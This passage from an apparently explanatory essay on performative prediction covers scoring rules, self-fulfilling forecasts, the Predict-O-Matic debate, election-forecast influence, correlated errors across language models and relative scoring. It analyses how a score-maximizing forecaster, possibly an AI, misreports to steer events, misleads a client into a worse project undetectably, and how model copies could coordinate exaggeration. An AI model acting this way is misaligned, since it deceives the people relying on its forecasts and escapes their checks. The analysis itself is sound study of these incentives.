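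The forecaster's preference among accurate reports helps explain why the best report is often inaccurate. When a = 1 in the linear model, every report on the bond measure is accurate, and 0.9 scores higher than 0.6. If the influence a is slightly lower, at 0.95, and the base chance is 0.6, the only accurate report is 0.6. But a report of 0.9 still raises the chance to 0.885 and scores −0.102, compared with −0.24 for 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues use this argument to prove that for any strictly proper rule, and any accurate report other than complete certainty, there is a pattern of influence under which that report is the only accurate one but another report scores higher.

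### Whether predictability is a goal about the world

One reason to deny that this is a preference about the world is that the forecaster does not favour any particular result. A person who wants the bank to survive is disappointed if it fails. The newspaper's forecaster, paid by the Brier score, would be equally happy whether a run was certain to happen or certain not to. If readers responded in the mirror-image way, with the middle fixed point at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the same forecaster would report 0, and the chance of a run would be 5.4%. The forecaster's utility is the same in both cases. The difference comes from the readers, whose behaviour makes one certainty slightly easier to approach than the other.

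But that indifference doesn't protect the depositors. A forecaster who doesn't care whether the event happens, but wants the outcome to be predictable, will push towards whichever outcome is easier to make certain, and will push hard when the two are almost equally good. Observers who saw only this bank would find it hard to tell the forecaster from someone who wanted a run. They would need to see the forecaster in other situations, such as the mirror-image one.

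The preference also passes the hypothetical button test. Before the report is due, a forecaster who expects a coin toss to decide the vote would give up as much as 0.25 points to replace the toss with a certain pass, and just as much for a certain failure. This is a preference about the world in the sense that it would lead the forecaster to change the world. But it ranks the chances at the time of the report, so a list of which measures passed and which failed would not show how well it had been satisfied.

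A forecaster's preference for predictable outcomes can hurt a client even when every scored forecast is accurate. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose a client must choose between two projects, one with a 0.5 chance of success and the other with 0.25. The client asks for a forecast of each, carries out the project with the higher forecast, and scores only that forecast, since the other project never happens. If the forecaster is honest, the client chooses the first project and the forecaster scores −0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first project and the true 0.25 for the second, the client chooses the second, and the forecaster's expected score rises to about −0.19. This halves the client's chance of success, and the client will find nothing wrong when checking the scored forecast against results.

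One remedy is to pay the forecaster only for accuracy, however unpredictable the outcome is. But a single result does not show how much of the miss came from inaccuracy and how much from unpredictability. If the forecaster said 0.6 and the measure failed, the squared miss is 0.36, whether the true chance was 0.6 or 0.1. Boeken and colleagues show that a client who sees several independent results under the same conditions can estimate the divergence between the forecast and the true chance without bias, and base the payment on that estimate. An accurate forecaster then expects the same payment whatever the true chance is. The method needs at least two results for each condition, so it suits forecasts of traffic on a route better than forecasts of a single bond vote.

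### Predict-O-Matic and the replies to it

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, described this worry early and informally in a 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. In the story, a start-up is building a machine to answer the public's questions about the future. An intern objects that people will act on the answers, so several different answers could each come true if the machine gave it, and the machine will have to choose one somehow. If it chooses the answer that minimizes its errors, it will steer events towards what is easy to predict.

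The other characters disagree about what the machine would do. A mathematician says the machine's learning procedure only adjusts its answers to resemble past observations, which is different from planning to obtain a reward. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, and an engineer suggests it might even maximize prediction error. Demski did not mean any of the characters to be right, and called the engineer's idea speculative.

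The engineer's idea is less odd than it sounds, because a market rewards traders for improving on the current price. The forecaster rewarded for improvement over a fixed baseline of 0.3 is a similar case. Unpredictability lowers the scores of the forecast and the baseline by the same amount, so it cancels, and an accurate forecaster expects a reward of (q − 0.3)². An even chance is now worth 0.04 and a chance of 0.2 only 0.01, although 0.2 is more predictable. A certain pass, the result furthest from the baseline, is worth 0.49. This forecaster still prefers extremes, since the curve is still convex, but it now wants events it can predict that will surprise others.

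Two days after the story appeared, John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would not produce self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He compared it with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued and is about to say so in a column. The analyst realizes that the column will make investors sell, after which the company will no longer be overvalued, and so looks for a column that will still be true once people have read it. A program that only looks for patterns in its data would not take this extra step. It would treat data about itself like any other data, and while computing an answer it would not yet have one whose effects it could check. He offered the prize for the first clear account of how this could go wrong.

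Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. A predictor whose data describe its own behaviour needs a model of that behaviour, and reusing its existing prediction machinery is simpler than storing a second copy. Hubinger thought this reuse would lead it to recognize the predictor in its data as itself. John_Maxwell answered that a predictor can be good at predicting its own outputs without recognizing itself as their source.

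Lukas Finnveden traced part of the disagreement to an assumption about training. If the machine is graded on outcomes fixed in advance, its answers cannot affect them, and Finnveden agreed that it would probably not look for self-fulfilling answers. If it is graded on events that follow its answers, versions that find self-fulfilling answers will score better and training will favour them. John_Maxwell said that the second setup sounded more like reinforcement learning and was not the design he had in mind.

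Vanessa Kosoy described a predictor that ends up making a self-fulfilling prophecy without any preference for one. In each round it announces A or B at random, in proportion to how often it expects each to occur. A occurs 99% of the time when the predictor announces A, and B always occurs when it announces B. The predictor assumes that its announcements have no effect and learns from the results. When it announces B in half the rounds, B occurs in 50.5% of them, so it raises its estimate and announces B more often. B continues to occur slightly more often than it is announced, until the predictor announces only B.

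Kosoy's predictor reaches the most predictable result without optimizing for predictability. In the bond measure example with a = 0.5, a predictor that repeatedly replaced its report with the observed frequency of passes would settle at 0.6, which is accurate, while one that maximized its expected score would move away from 0.6. Self-fulfilling forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the forecaster has a preference for them.

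People can also change their behaviour in ways that make a prediction more accurate. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two. After each of five rounds they saw an AI's prediction, their own choice and their winnings. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because more people took two, but its accuracy hardly changed when it always predicted one. The payoffs may explain part of the rise. In Newcomb's problem, the classic version of this game, the main box is empty if the predictor expects the player to take both, so players who kept taking one box would have had good reason to switch.

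## How the degree of influence changes the best forecast

Even a forecaster with little influence can raise its expected score by misreporting. The linear model, in which q = a·r + (1 − a)·p, shows how far it should go. Let d be the distance from the base chance to the report, r − p. The report then misses the chance it induces by (1 − a)·d, and the chance itself has moved by a·d. Putting both into the expected Brier score, and subtracting the score of the honest report p, gives the gain from misreporting:

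a(2p − 1)·d − (1 − 2a)·d²

The first term comes from pushing the vote away from an even chance, and it grows in proportion to d. The second is the net loss in expected score from the misreport, and it grows with d². A small enough misreport in the right direction therefore always raises the expected score, unless the influence is zero or the base chance is exactly 0.5. Chan proves the same result for every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike.

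When a is below one half, the gain is a downward-opening parabola in d, and its peak gives the best report:

r* = p + a(2p − 1)/(2 − 4a)

If the formula gives a number above 1 or below 0, the best report is 1 or 0. The results below are for the bond measure with a base chance of 0.6.

| Influence (a) | Best report | Induced chance | Error of the report | Gain over reporting 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
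| −0.3 | 0.581 | 0.606 | 0.024 | 0.00056 |
| 0.1 | 0.6125 | 0.601 | 0.011 | 0.000125 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.0525 | 0.00225 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.008 |
| 0.444 | 1 | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

At an influence of 0.1, the forecaster shades its report by about one percentage point. At 0.4 it reports 0.8, and from about 0.444 it reports certainty. The shading accelerates because the net penalty for a misreport of size d is (1 − 2a)d², which shrinks toward zero as influence approaches one half. The misreport adds (1 − a)²d² of inaccuracy, but moving the chance by a·d also removes an extra a²d² of unpredictability. Above one half, the expected score is a parabola in the report that opens upward, so the best report is always 0 or 1.

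The forecaster needs less influence to claim certainty when the vote is already lopsided. If the base chance p is above 0.5, it forecasts 100% once its degree of influence a reaches 2(1 − p)/(3 − 2p), which is one sixth when p is 0.9.

The error rises with influence until the forecaster first claims certainty, then falls as influence increases further. A client who checked only accuracy would rate the forecaster with an influence of 0.9 above the one with 0.4, although the first has moved the measure's chance by 36 percentage points and the second by 8.

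The first row shows a self-defeating forecast, where *a* is negative and a higher forecast lowers the chance. Chan's linear model has *a* between 0 and 1, but the algebra also works for negative values. The forecaster understates the measure's prospects, which improves them slightly. It adjusts its report only a quarter as much as it would at *a* = 0.3, because each adjustment now moves the chance in the opposite direction and widens the gap between the two.

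### Why a small influence is barely worth using

Substituting the best report into the gain gives

a²(2p − 1)²/(4 − 8a)

as long as the best report is still short of 0 or 1. For small a, doubling the influence doubles the distortion but quadruples the reward. The effect on the vote also grows with the square of a, since the chance moves by a times the distortion. At a = 0.1 the forecaster misstates the chance by a little over one percentage point and changes it by about an eighth of a point. A forecaster with weak influence thus mostly misinforms its readers, and hardly steers them.

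The reward at that level is also hard to notice. A forecaster that reports 0.6 scores either −0.16 or −0.36, so chance can change its score by 0.2 from one forecast to the next. It would have to make about 600,000 such forecasts before the standard error of its average score fell to 0.000125, the size of the gain. At a = 0.3, about 1,900 forecasts would be enough for the standard error to match the gain. A forecaster that understands its audience can calculate the best report without these trials, but one that learns only from its scores could easily miss the gain.

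Chan derived the formula for r* in a model where a client who catches a misreport in an audit imposes a penalty. If the expected penalty is (r − p)², the best report at a = 0.3 falls from 0.675 to about 0.621. Heavier penalties bring it closer to the honest report of 0.6 but never all the way, because the penalty's slope is zero at the honest report while the slope of the reward for moving the vote is not. Chan proposes paying a fixed fee, whatever the outcome, and relying on the audit alone. Chan acknowledges that this assumes the chance of failing an audit depends on the report's distance from the true p, which a client may be unable to judge.

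The size of the distortion also depends on the scoring rule. At a = 0.3, the best report under the logarithmic score is about 0.666, slightly less than under the Brier score. At a = 0.5, the best report is about 0.82 under the logarithmic score and 1 under the Brier score, because only the logarithmic score penalizes a false claim of certainty without limit.

### Responses that are not straight lines

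Suppose the induced chance changes smoothly with the report, but not necessarily in a straight line, and let a now stand for its slope at the report in question. From a lemma that Oesterheld and colleagues prove, it follows that any best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

r − q = a·G′(r)/G″(r)

As before, G′(r) is the score for a pass minus the score for a failure, and G″(r) measures how sharply the convex curve G bends. The forecaster exaggerates until the penalty for further inaccuracy, which depends on G″, cancels the reward a·G′ for moving the chance. For the Brier score, the right-hand side is a(2r − 1)/2. At a = 0.3 and r = 0.675, this is 0.0525, the error in the table.

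A report is accurate when the left-hand side is zero. For a best report, this happens only if the audience doesn't respond to small changes around that report or if G′ is zero there, which under the Brier score happens only at 0.5. Either would be a coincidence. In their Theorem 2, Oesterheld and colleagues draw the audience's response at random from a distribution of smooth curves that does not favour any particular value or slope. They prove that, with probability one, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both accurate and performatively optimal, their term for having the highest expected score once the report's influence is counted. Reports of 0 and 1 are exceptions because the audience's response may make them come true.

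That theorem does not give the size of the error, which can be tiny, as the formula for r − q shows. Theorem 3 bounds the error by the influence multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the scoring rule. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the error is at most half the influence. Oesterheld and colleagues found by simulation that linear responses reach this bound for every influence up to one half. At a = 0.3, the error is largest when the base chance is about 0.79. The forecaster then declares the measure certain to pass, although the induced chance is 0.85.

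For the logarithmic score, the ceiling is about 0.22 times the influence, less than half as high. This figure makes the logarithmic score look somewhat better than it is, because an error of one percentage point matters more near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. For example, reporting 0.99 when the chance is 0.98 halves the apparent risk of failure. Oesterheld and colleagues also measured errors in log-odds, which account for this, and found that these errors remained large for events that were nearly certain.

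An almost accurate report can still be far from the only fully accurate one. Theorem 4 bounds this distance by the ceiling on the error divided by 1 − a, where a is the steepest slope of the response, so the guarantee weakens as a approaches 1. A response curve from the paper's supplement shows that this weakening is unavoidable. Suppose the measure's chance of passing is 0.8 for any forecast of 0.8 or above, and falls by 0.97 points for each point the forecast drops below 0.8. The only accurate report is 0.8, with an expected Brier score of −0.16. But a forecast of 0 lowers the chance to 0.024 and gets a higher expected score, −0.024. That forecast is off by only 2.4 percentage points, yet it makes the measure very likely to fail, when the accurate forecast would have left it likely to pass.

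### Scoring rules that shrink the error

Since the error depends on G′/G″, a client can reduce it when there are two outcomes by choosing a rule that makes this ratio small everywhere. Theorem 5 uses an exponential rule. If G(r) = e^(Kr)/K, the ratio is 1/K at every report, so the client can make the error as small as they like by choosing a large enough K. With K = 50, a = 0.5 and a base chance of 0.6, the forecaster reports 0.62 and the induced chance is 0.61. Under the Brier score, the same forecaster would report 1 and raise the chance to 0.8.

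The drawback is that the incentives for accuracy become very uneven. The penalty for a small misreport is proportional to G″, and with K = 50 it is about 70 billion times as large at a chance of 0.75 as at 0.25. A forecaster would therefore have far more reason to study events with a chance near 0.75 than events with a chance near 0.25. By Theorem 6, the client cannot avoid this by choosing a different formula. Under any rule that guarantees a small error, the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even among chances in the middle of the range. Oesterheld and colleagues consider it unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half.

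The exponential rule has another drawback, which matters more if the client is worried that the forecaster will steer events. Its G′ is positive everywhere, so an accurate forecaster always scores better when the event is more likely. In the bank-run example, where forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 were all accurate, this rule with K = 50 would lead the newspaper to report about 0.93, which would make a run 92% likely. The forecast would be nearly accurate, but its effect on the bank would be close to that of 0.9, the worst of the three.

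Uneven stakes are not enough when there are three outcomes. Suppose the town may also postpone the vote. The possible reports then fill a triangle instead of a line, and the points where G has the same value form contour lines, as on a map. An audience might respond to a report shifted sideways along a contour by moving the chances uphill, to where accurate reports score better. The client can deter this shift only if the slope of G changes direction quickly along the contour. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, some contour has a stretch too straight for that. It follows that for any given influence, there is a level of error that no rule can rule out for every audience (Theorem 7). As influence shrinks, this level falls no faster than in proportion to it. The minimum they prove is only a little over 1% of the influence when influence is small, so although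 no rule for three outcomes is perfect, a fairly good one may exist.

To see how large errors are under an ordinary scoring rule, they simulated the Brier score with five outcomes. They drew 1,000 linear responses at random, searched for the best report under each, and abandoned 52 runs that had not finished within 120 seconds. In the remaining 948, the straight-line distance between the report and the distribution it induced, measured across all five probabilities, had a mean of 0.100 and a median of about 0.076. With two outcomes, a distance of 0.1 would be an error of about seven percentage points. The average distance from the report to the accurate report was 0.152.

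In the average run, changing the report could shift the outcome probabilities by more than half the size of the change, so the results describe highly influential forecasters rather than typical ones. Error correlated more strongly with how far the accurate report was from giving all five outcomes equal probability (0.41) than with influence (0.31). Similarly, the distortion in the two-outcome formula depends on 2p − 1 as well as on a.

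### How strongly published forecasts move elections

Whether this matters in practice depends on how large *a* is for real forecasts. Most of the evidence concerns elections, and it is stronger on whether people vote than on who wins.

The main evidence in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) comes from a voting game with 1,171 participants. Each participant started with $15 and played five rounds on a randomly assigned team. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Participants gained $2 when their team won a round and lost $2 when it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a projected vote share and a probability of victory, both set at random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the probability was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. The projected vote share had no detectable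 effect.

These are effects on turnout, while the quantity a measures the effect on the result. If supporters of both sides stay at home equally often, turnout falls but the favourite's chance hardly changes. The researchers found this symmetry in their game but mention it only in a footnote. Their argument that forecasts might have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 also relies on the fact that the audience for such forecasts leaned left. On that view, forecasts of a Clinton victory kept more of her supporters at home than of her opponent's.

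A rough calculation suggests what value of a this could produce. Suppose 15% of voters follow forecasts, two thirds of these support the favourite, and a forecast of 0.7 instead of 0.5 keeps 3.4% of the followers on each side at home. The favourite then loses 0.34% of the electorate and the opponent 0.17%, so the lead shrinks by 0.17 percentage points. If the final margin has a standard deviation of about 5 points, this lowers the favourite's chance of winning a close race by about 1.4 points. The forecast rose by 20 points, so a is about −0.07. Even if every follower supported the favourite, a would be only about −0.2.

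The figure also depends on how close the race is. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that small shifts in the vote matter more at 50/50 than at 55/45. With the same 5-point uncertainty, the influence in a 55/45 race would be about a seventh as large. The forecaster's temptation depends on a multiplied by 2p − 1, so it is zero in a tied race, where influence is greatest but 2p − 1 is zero, and small in a lopsided race, where there is little influence. On these assumptions, the temptation is strongest when the favourite has about a four in five chance of winning.

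Even the turnout effect is disputed. The statistician Andrew Gelman collected the main objections in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said the study should not have been published because participants who saw probabilities were underconfident, not overconfident. Gelman could not find evidence for this in the paper, but it is there. In a separate survey of 4,151 people, Westwood and colleagues told some participants that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning, and these participants put the chance at 69.9% on average. They also expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote, although the forecast corresponded to 55%. It is unclear from the study whether underestimating the chance of winning or overestimating the vote share affects the decision to vote.

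Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar experiments with Lucy Shen, reported no significant effect on intentions to vote among 854 people in four studies. One reply in defense of the voting game was that about 93% of respondents in a survey by the game's researchers said they would vote, whatever forecast they saw, which leaves little room for an effect on stated intentions to appear. Gelman thought the null result too noisy to be informative and remained undecided about whether forecasts can swing an election. That seems right, because although voting in the game cost money, much as real voting takes effort, people may change a one-dollar decision on a screen in response to a forecast far more readily than they change a habit of voting.

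For a later study, *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a forecasting website for the 2022 races for governor and recruited 1,327 participants in 15 American states. Participants' intentions to take part in elections rose only slightly. The forecast's visual design mattered more. When a Republican was the favourite, participants who saw the forecast as a pair of shaded bars rated their intention to vote 0.78 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who saw a single field of dots. Influence may therefore depend on how a forecast is presented as well as on its number. However, the participants were unusually engaged, with 77% saying they had voted, compared with a national turnout of 46%.

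Even the sign of *a* is unclear from their written answers. About 9% said that seeing their candidate ahead might discourage voting, and 7% said it might encourage it. When their candidate was behind, 6% mentioned discouragement and 9% encouragement. *When Predictions Become News* describes the bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the apparent winner. This would make *a* positive, while complacency among the favourite's supporters would make it negative. In a large electorate the two effects could largely cancel out.

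Forecasts can influence other forecasts much more than they influence events. On election night in 2018, an error in FiveThirtyEight's live model raised the Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives to about 60%. Westwood and colleagues note that the odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that yields on American government bonds briefly rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Most people had already voted by then, so the mistaken forecast could move prices but hardly affect the result.

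Published probabilities now reach more people than they did at the time of these studies. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), the prediction market Kalshi agreed to supply its odds to CNN and CNBC. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Fortune (2026) reported that billions of dollars could be traded on the results, and that local officials were discussing how to teach voters that market odds are not polls or vote counts. A larger audience can increase a forecast's influence only if the forecast changes what people do, and the experiments so far suggest that most people would act the same way without it. A forecast for a single official who will act on it could easily have an influence of one half or more.

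### Whether score-seeking turns into steering at some point

In the linear model, there is no threshold of influence at which the motive to steer begins. Forecasters with influences of 0.01 and 0.4 maximize the same score, and both shade their reports to move the vote. Under the Brier score, behaviour changes smoothly between these two levels of influence, so any line between seeking a good score and steering the outcome would be arbitrary.

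There is one exception, at a base chance of exactly 0.5. When the influence is below one half, the honest report of 0.5 has the highest expected Brier score. Above one half, it has the lowest, and forecasts of a certain pass and a certain failure tie for the highest. The turning point depends on the scoring rule. Under the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, a claim of certainty beats the honest report once the influence exceeds about 0.414. Under the logarithmic score, the turning point is again one half, but the change is more gradual, and the best reports at an influence of 0.52 are about 0.67 and 0.33. Base chances near 0.5 almost have a threshold. At 0.51, the best forecast under the Brier score is 0.53 when the influence is 0.4, and it becomes a claim of certainty once the influence reaches 0.495.

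Any fixed penalty for misreporting also creates a threshold, because misreporting gains the forecaster very little when its influence is small. Suppose that being caught in a deliberate misstatement, or disliking one, is equivalent to losing 0.001 points. With a base chance of 0.6, misreporting is then worthwhile only when the influence exceeds about 0.23, and with a base chance of 0.8, only when it exceeds about 0.09. Whether misreporting is worthwhile therefore depends on the forecaster's scruples and the closeness of the vote as much as on the forecaster's influence. For the election forecaster with an influence of −0.07, the best report at a base chance of 0.6 is 0.594, which gains about 0.00004 points, so a penalty of 0.0001 points would be enough to make honest reporting the better choice.

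## How a forecaster's share of the audience limits its influence

Few voters see only one forecast. A newspaper, a pollster and a betting site may each publish a chance that the bond measure will pass, and voters may respond to some blend of the three. Suppose the town responds to a weighted average of the published reports. A forecaster's share, w, is the weight of its report in that average, and the shares add up to one. If k is how far the chance of passing moves per unit of change in the average, the induced chance is

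q = k × (average report) + (1 − k)·p

The influence a of a forecaster with a share w of the audience is then w·k. When k is 0.3, a forecaster with the whole audience has an influence of 0.3, and one with a tenth of the audience has an influence of 0.03.

### One forecaster, ten or a hundred

Suppose each forecaster receives its own Brier score and chooses its best report given what the others publish. The reports form a Nash equilibrium if no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. The condition for a lone forecaster's best report, r − q = a(2r − 1)/2, still applies to each of them, with w·k in place of a. If all the forecasters have equal shares and report the same r, the average is also r, and solving for it gives

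r = p + w·k·(2p − 1) / (2(1 − k − w·k))

For a base chance of 0.6 and k = 0.3, the results are:

| Forecasters | Each one's report | Induced chance | Error of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.0525 |
| 10, independent | 0.6045 | 0.6013 | 0.0031 |
| 100, independent | 0.6004 | 0.6001 | 0.0003 |
| 10, acting together | 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.0525 |

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version (Theorem 11 in their supplement) for a simplified prediction market in which a trader's share is its fraction of the capital. In equilibrium, each trader's error has the same limit as a lone forecaster's, except that the trader's share times the steepness of the audience's response replaces the forecaster's influence. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the limit is w·k/2, which is 0.015 for each of the ten independent forecasters. The theorem assumes that all traders report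 at once and know how the audience responds, and it does not establish that an equilibrium exists.

The market's average forecast can be inaccurate even when forecasters with small shares of the audience are accurate. Suppose k is 0.6, one forecaster has half the audience, and fifty others split the rest equally. In equilibrium, the large forecaster reports 0.712 and the small ones report 0.649. The average is 0.681, but the induced chance is 0.648. Oesterheld and colleagues note that readers would do better to follow the small forecasters, but if everyone did, the audience would no longer be responding to the average.

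Accurate reports can also be far from the base chance. If k is 0.9, ten equal forecasters have an influence of 0.09 each. A lone forecaster with that influence would report about 0.611. But when there are ten, the other nine raise the chance that each one is forecasting, and in the only equilibrium all ten report 1, which makes the chance 0.96. Each is off by 0.04, within the theorem's limit of 0.045, yet together they have raised the measure's chance by 36 percentage points. A hundred forecasters facing the same audience would report about 0.61. The stronger the audience's total response, the smaller the shares must be to keep the vote near its base chance.

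### Acting together, and copies of one model

Ten forecasters who change their reports together have a joint influence of k, so with k back at 0.3 their best common report is 0.675, the same as for a lone forecaster. Each then expects a score of −0.2378, compared with −0.2397 when they act independently. The agreement is hard to keep, because if nine of them report 0.675, the tenth does best to report about 0.625, which raises its own score to −0.2354. A more lopsided vote raises everyone's score, but an inaccurate report lowers only the score of the forecaster who makes it, so each gains by leaving the exaggeration to the others.

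Copies of one AI model might not face this difficulty. If ten publishers get their forecasts from the same model, the model's share of the audience is the sum of theirs. Copies that maximize their own scores and treat the other reports as fixed would still report 0.604, as any ten independent forecasters would. But copies that expect the others to report the same number they do would report 0.675, even without communicating.

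Forecasts from different models are also similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure is hard to interpret because each error is the forecast minus an outcome that is the same for every model. Two forecasters who picked unrelated numbers near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would have an error correlation of about 0.96 if half the questions resolved "yes".

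Comparing the forecasts themselves avoids this problem. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compares five models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to those of Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting differed more. The researchers then tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination used four models. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, but excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because other models could replace them. The sample is small and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the sizes of the differences.

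Studies of multiple-choice questions also find that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

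Ten honest, well-informed forecasters would also agree, so none of this is evidence of coordination. But similar forecasters make similar honest mistakes, which do not average out. If each of ten reports is typically off by 5 percentage points, their average is typically off by 1.6 points when the errors are independent and by 4.8 when their correlation is 0.9. An audience that consults several models may therefore be less protected from a shared mistake than it would expect from the number of forecasts.

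### Performative power

Economists usually measure a firm's power by its share of a market, which requires deciding where the market ends. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes measuring a firm's effect on people directly. A firm's performative power, P, is the largest average change in each person's data that the firm could cause through any one action, such as deploying a different predictor. In the bond example, we can treat the vote as the only data point. A lone forecaster that has an influence of 0.3 and now reports 0.6 could lower the bond's chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.42 by reporting 0, so its power is 0.18. With a tenth of the audience, its power would be 0.018.

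Hardt and colleagues show that a firm with little power gains little from steering. They compare a predictor trained on existing data with the predictor that has the lowest loss once its own effects count. The second predictor's loss is lower by at most 4·L·P, where L is how fast the loss can change as the data change. Any two sets of data the firm could bring about are within 2P of each other, so a predictor's loss differs by at most 2·L·P between them. Each predictor's loss therefore changes by at most 2·L·P between the existing data and the data that predictor would bring about. The trained predictor does at least as well as the other on the existing data, so after both changes its loss can be higher by at most 4·L·P.

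The bound is about 320 times the bond forecaster's actual gain. The squared miss can change by at most 1 when the outcome flips, so L is 1 and the bound is 0.72, compared with an actual gain of 0.00225. The bound shrinks in proportion to power, while the actual gain shrinks with the square of influence. The bound is useful mainly as a guarantee for firms whose power is close to zero.

With many firms, the equilibrium resembles the one for many forecasters. Hardt and colleagues consider firms that share a loss function and divide the power equally. As the number of firms grows, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point, where each predictor is best for the data that the firms together induce. For the bond forecasters, that point is the base chance of 0.6, the limit of the sequence 0.675, 0.6045, 0.6004. Firms that choose jointly, for instance because they have the same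 owners, regain the power of a monopoly, even though a regulator who measured each firm separately would find almost no power in any of them. They pick the performatively optimal point instead, as the ten coordinating forecasters do.

Power can also vanish with as few as two firms if people switch between them instead of averaging. In another of the paper's models, people put effort into meeting a firm's threshold for acceptance, such as a required score, and choose whichever of two firms sets the lower one. If neither firm will operate at a loss, competition pushes both thresholds to the minimum, leaving neither firm with any power. Forecasters might face similar pressure if readers abandoned anyone who exaggerated, but readers would first have to notice the exaggeration.

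### An experiment on search results

Search engines have large shares of their audience, and a ranking is partly a prediction of what people will want to click. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much the ranking itself changes what people click. They started from a European antitrust case in which regulators fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service.

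The researchers recruited 85 people, who installed a browser extension. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or combined these changes. From September 2023 to January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Nearly 99% of the clicks were on Google.

Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points, more than half. On pages with a shopping box, which accounted for 3.2% of the clicks, the box, the advertisements and a one-place drop together took away 66% of the top result's clicks. The search engine could make bigger changes than these, so the figures are lower bounds on its power over the people in the study. The participants were personal contacts of the researchers,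 but the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in Britain.

Whichever result the extension put on top received the most clicks. If a search engine predicted the most popular result and listed it first, several predictions could therefore have proved right, much as several forecasts of a bank run could have been accurate in the newspaper example. Relevance still mattered, because in the top position Google's own first choice drew more clicks than its second or third.

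### Paying for the difference between two scores

A client who cannot reduce a forecaster's share can change the payment instead. Suppose two forecasters report r and s, and the client pays each the difference between its own Brier score and its rival's. The first forecaster's expected payment is

(s − q)² − (r − q)²

Both scores contain the unpredictability term, −q(1 − q), so it cancels. Making the vote less close no longer pays in itself.

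To see whether honesty survives, let both forecasters start at the fixed point, which is the base chance p in the linear model. The first then changes its report by d, which moves the induced chance by a·d. The rival now misses by a·d and the first forecaster by (1 − a)·d, so the first forecaster's expected payment is

(a·d)² − ((1 − a)·d)² = −(1 − 2a)·d²

This is negative whenever a is below one half, so the misreport loses money. Under the plain Brier score, the gain from the same misreport was a(2p − 1)·d − (1 − 2a)·d². Relative scoring removes the first term, which rewards pushing the vote away from an even chance, and leaves the second. If the two forecasters have equal shares, each has an influence of k/2, which is below one half for any k below 1.

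A forecaster whose influence is above one half profits by making its rival wrong. For example, with an influence of 0.7, reporting 1 instead of 0.6 raises the chance of the event to 0.88. The forecaster's report is then off by 0.12 and its honest rival's by 0.28, so the forecaster's expected payment is 0.064.

The method also needs a well-informed rival. A rival who always reports 0.5 scores −0.25 whatever happens, so competing with that rival is equivalent to receiving the plain Brier score and restores the full motive to steer. If the accurate report is p and the rival reports s, the reward for pushing is 2a(p − s)·d. When the accurate report is 0.6 and the rival reports 0.55, the motive is half as strong as under the plain score. Subtracting the rival's score therefore changes what each forecaster wants to do. Oesterheld and colleagues remark, in describing their market model, that subtracting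 another trader's score makes no difference to the game, which is true for events the traders cannot affect.

### Zero-sum scores when a client chooses between actions

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) applies the same idea to clients who ask for a forecast for each available action before choosing one. In Othman and Sandholm's example, two projects have a 0.5 and a 0.25 chance of success, and a lone forecaster gains by reporting 0.2 for the better project.

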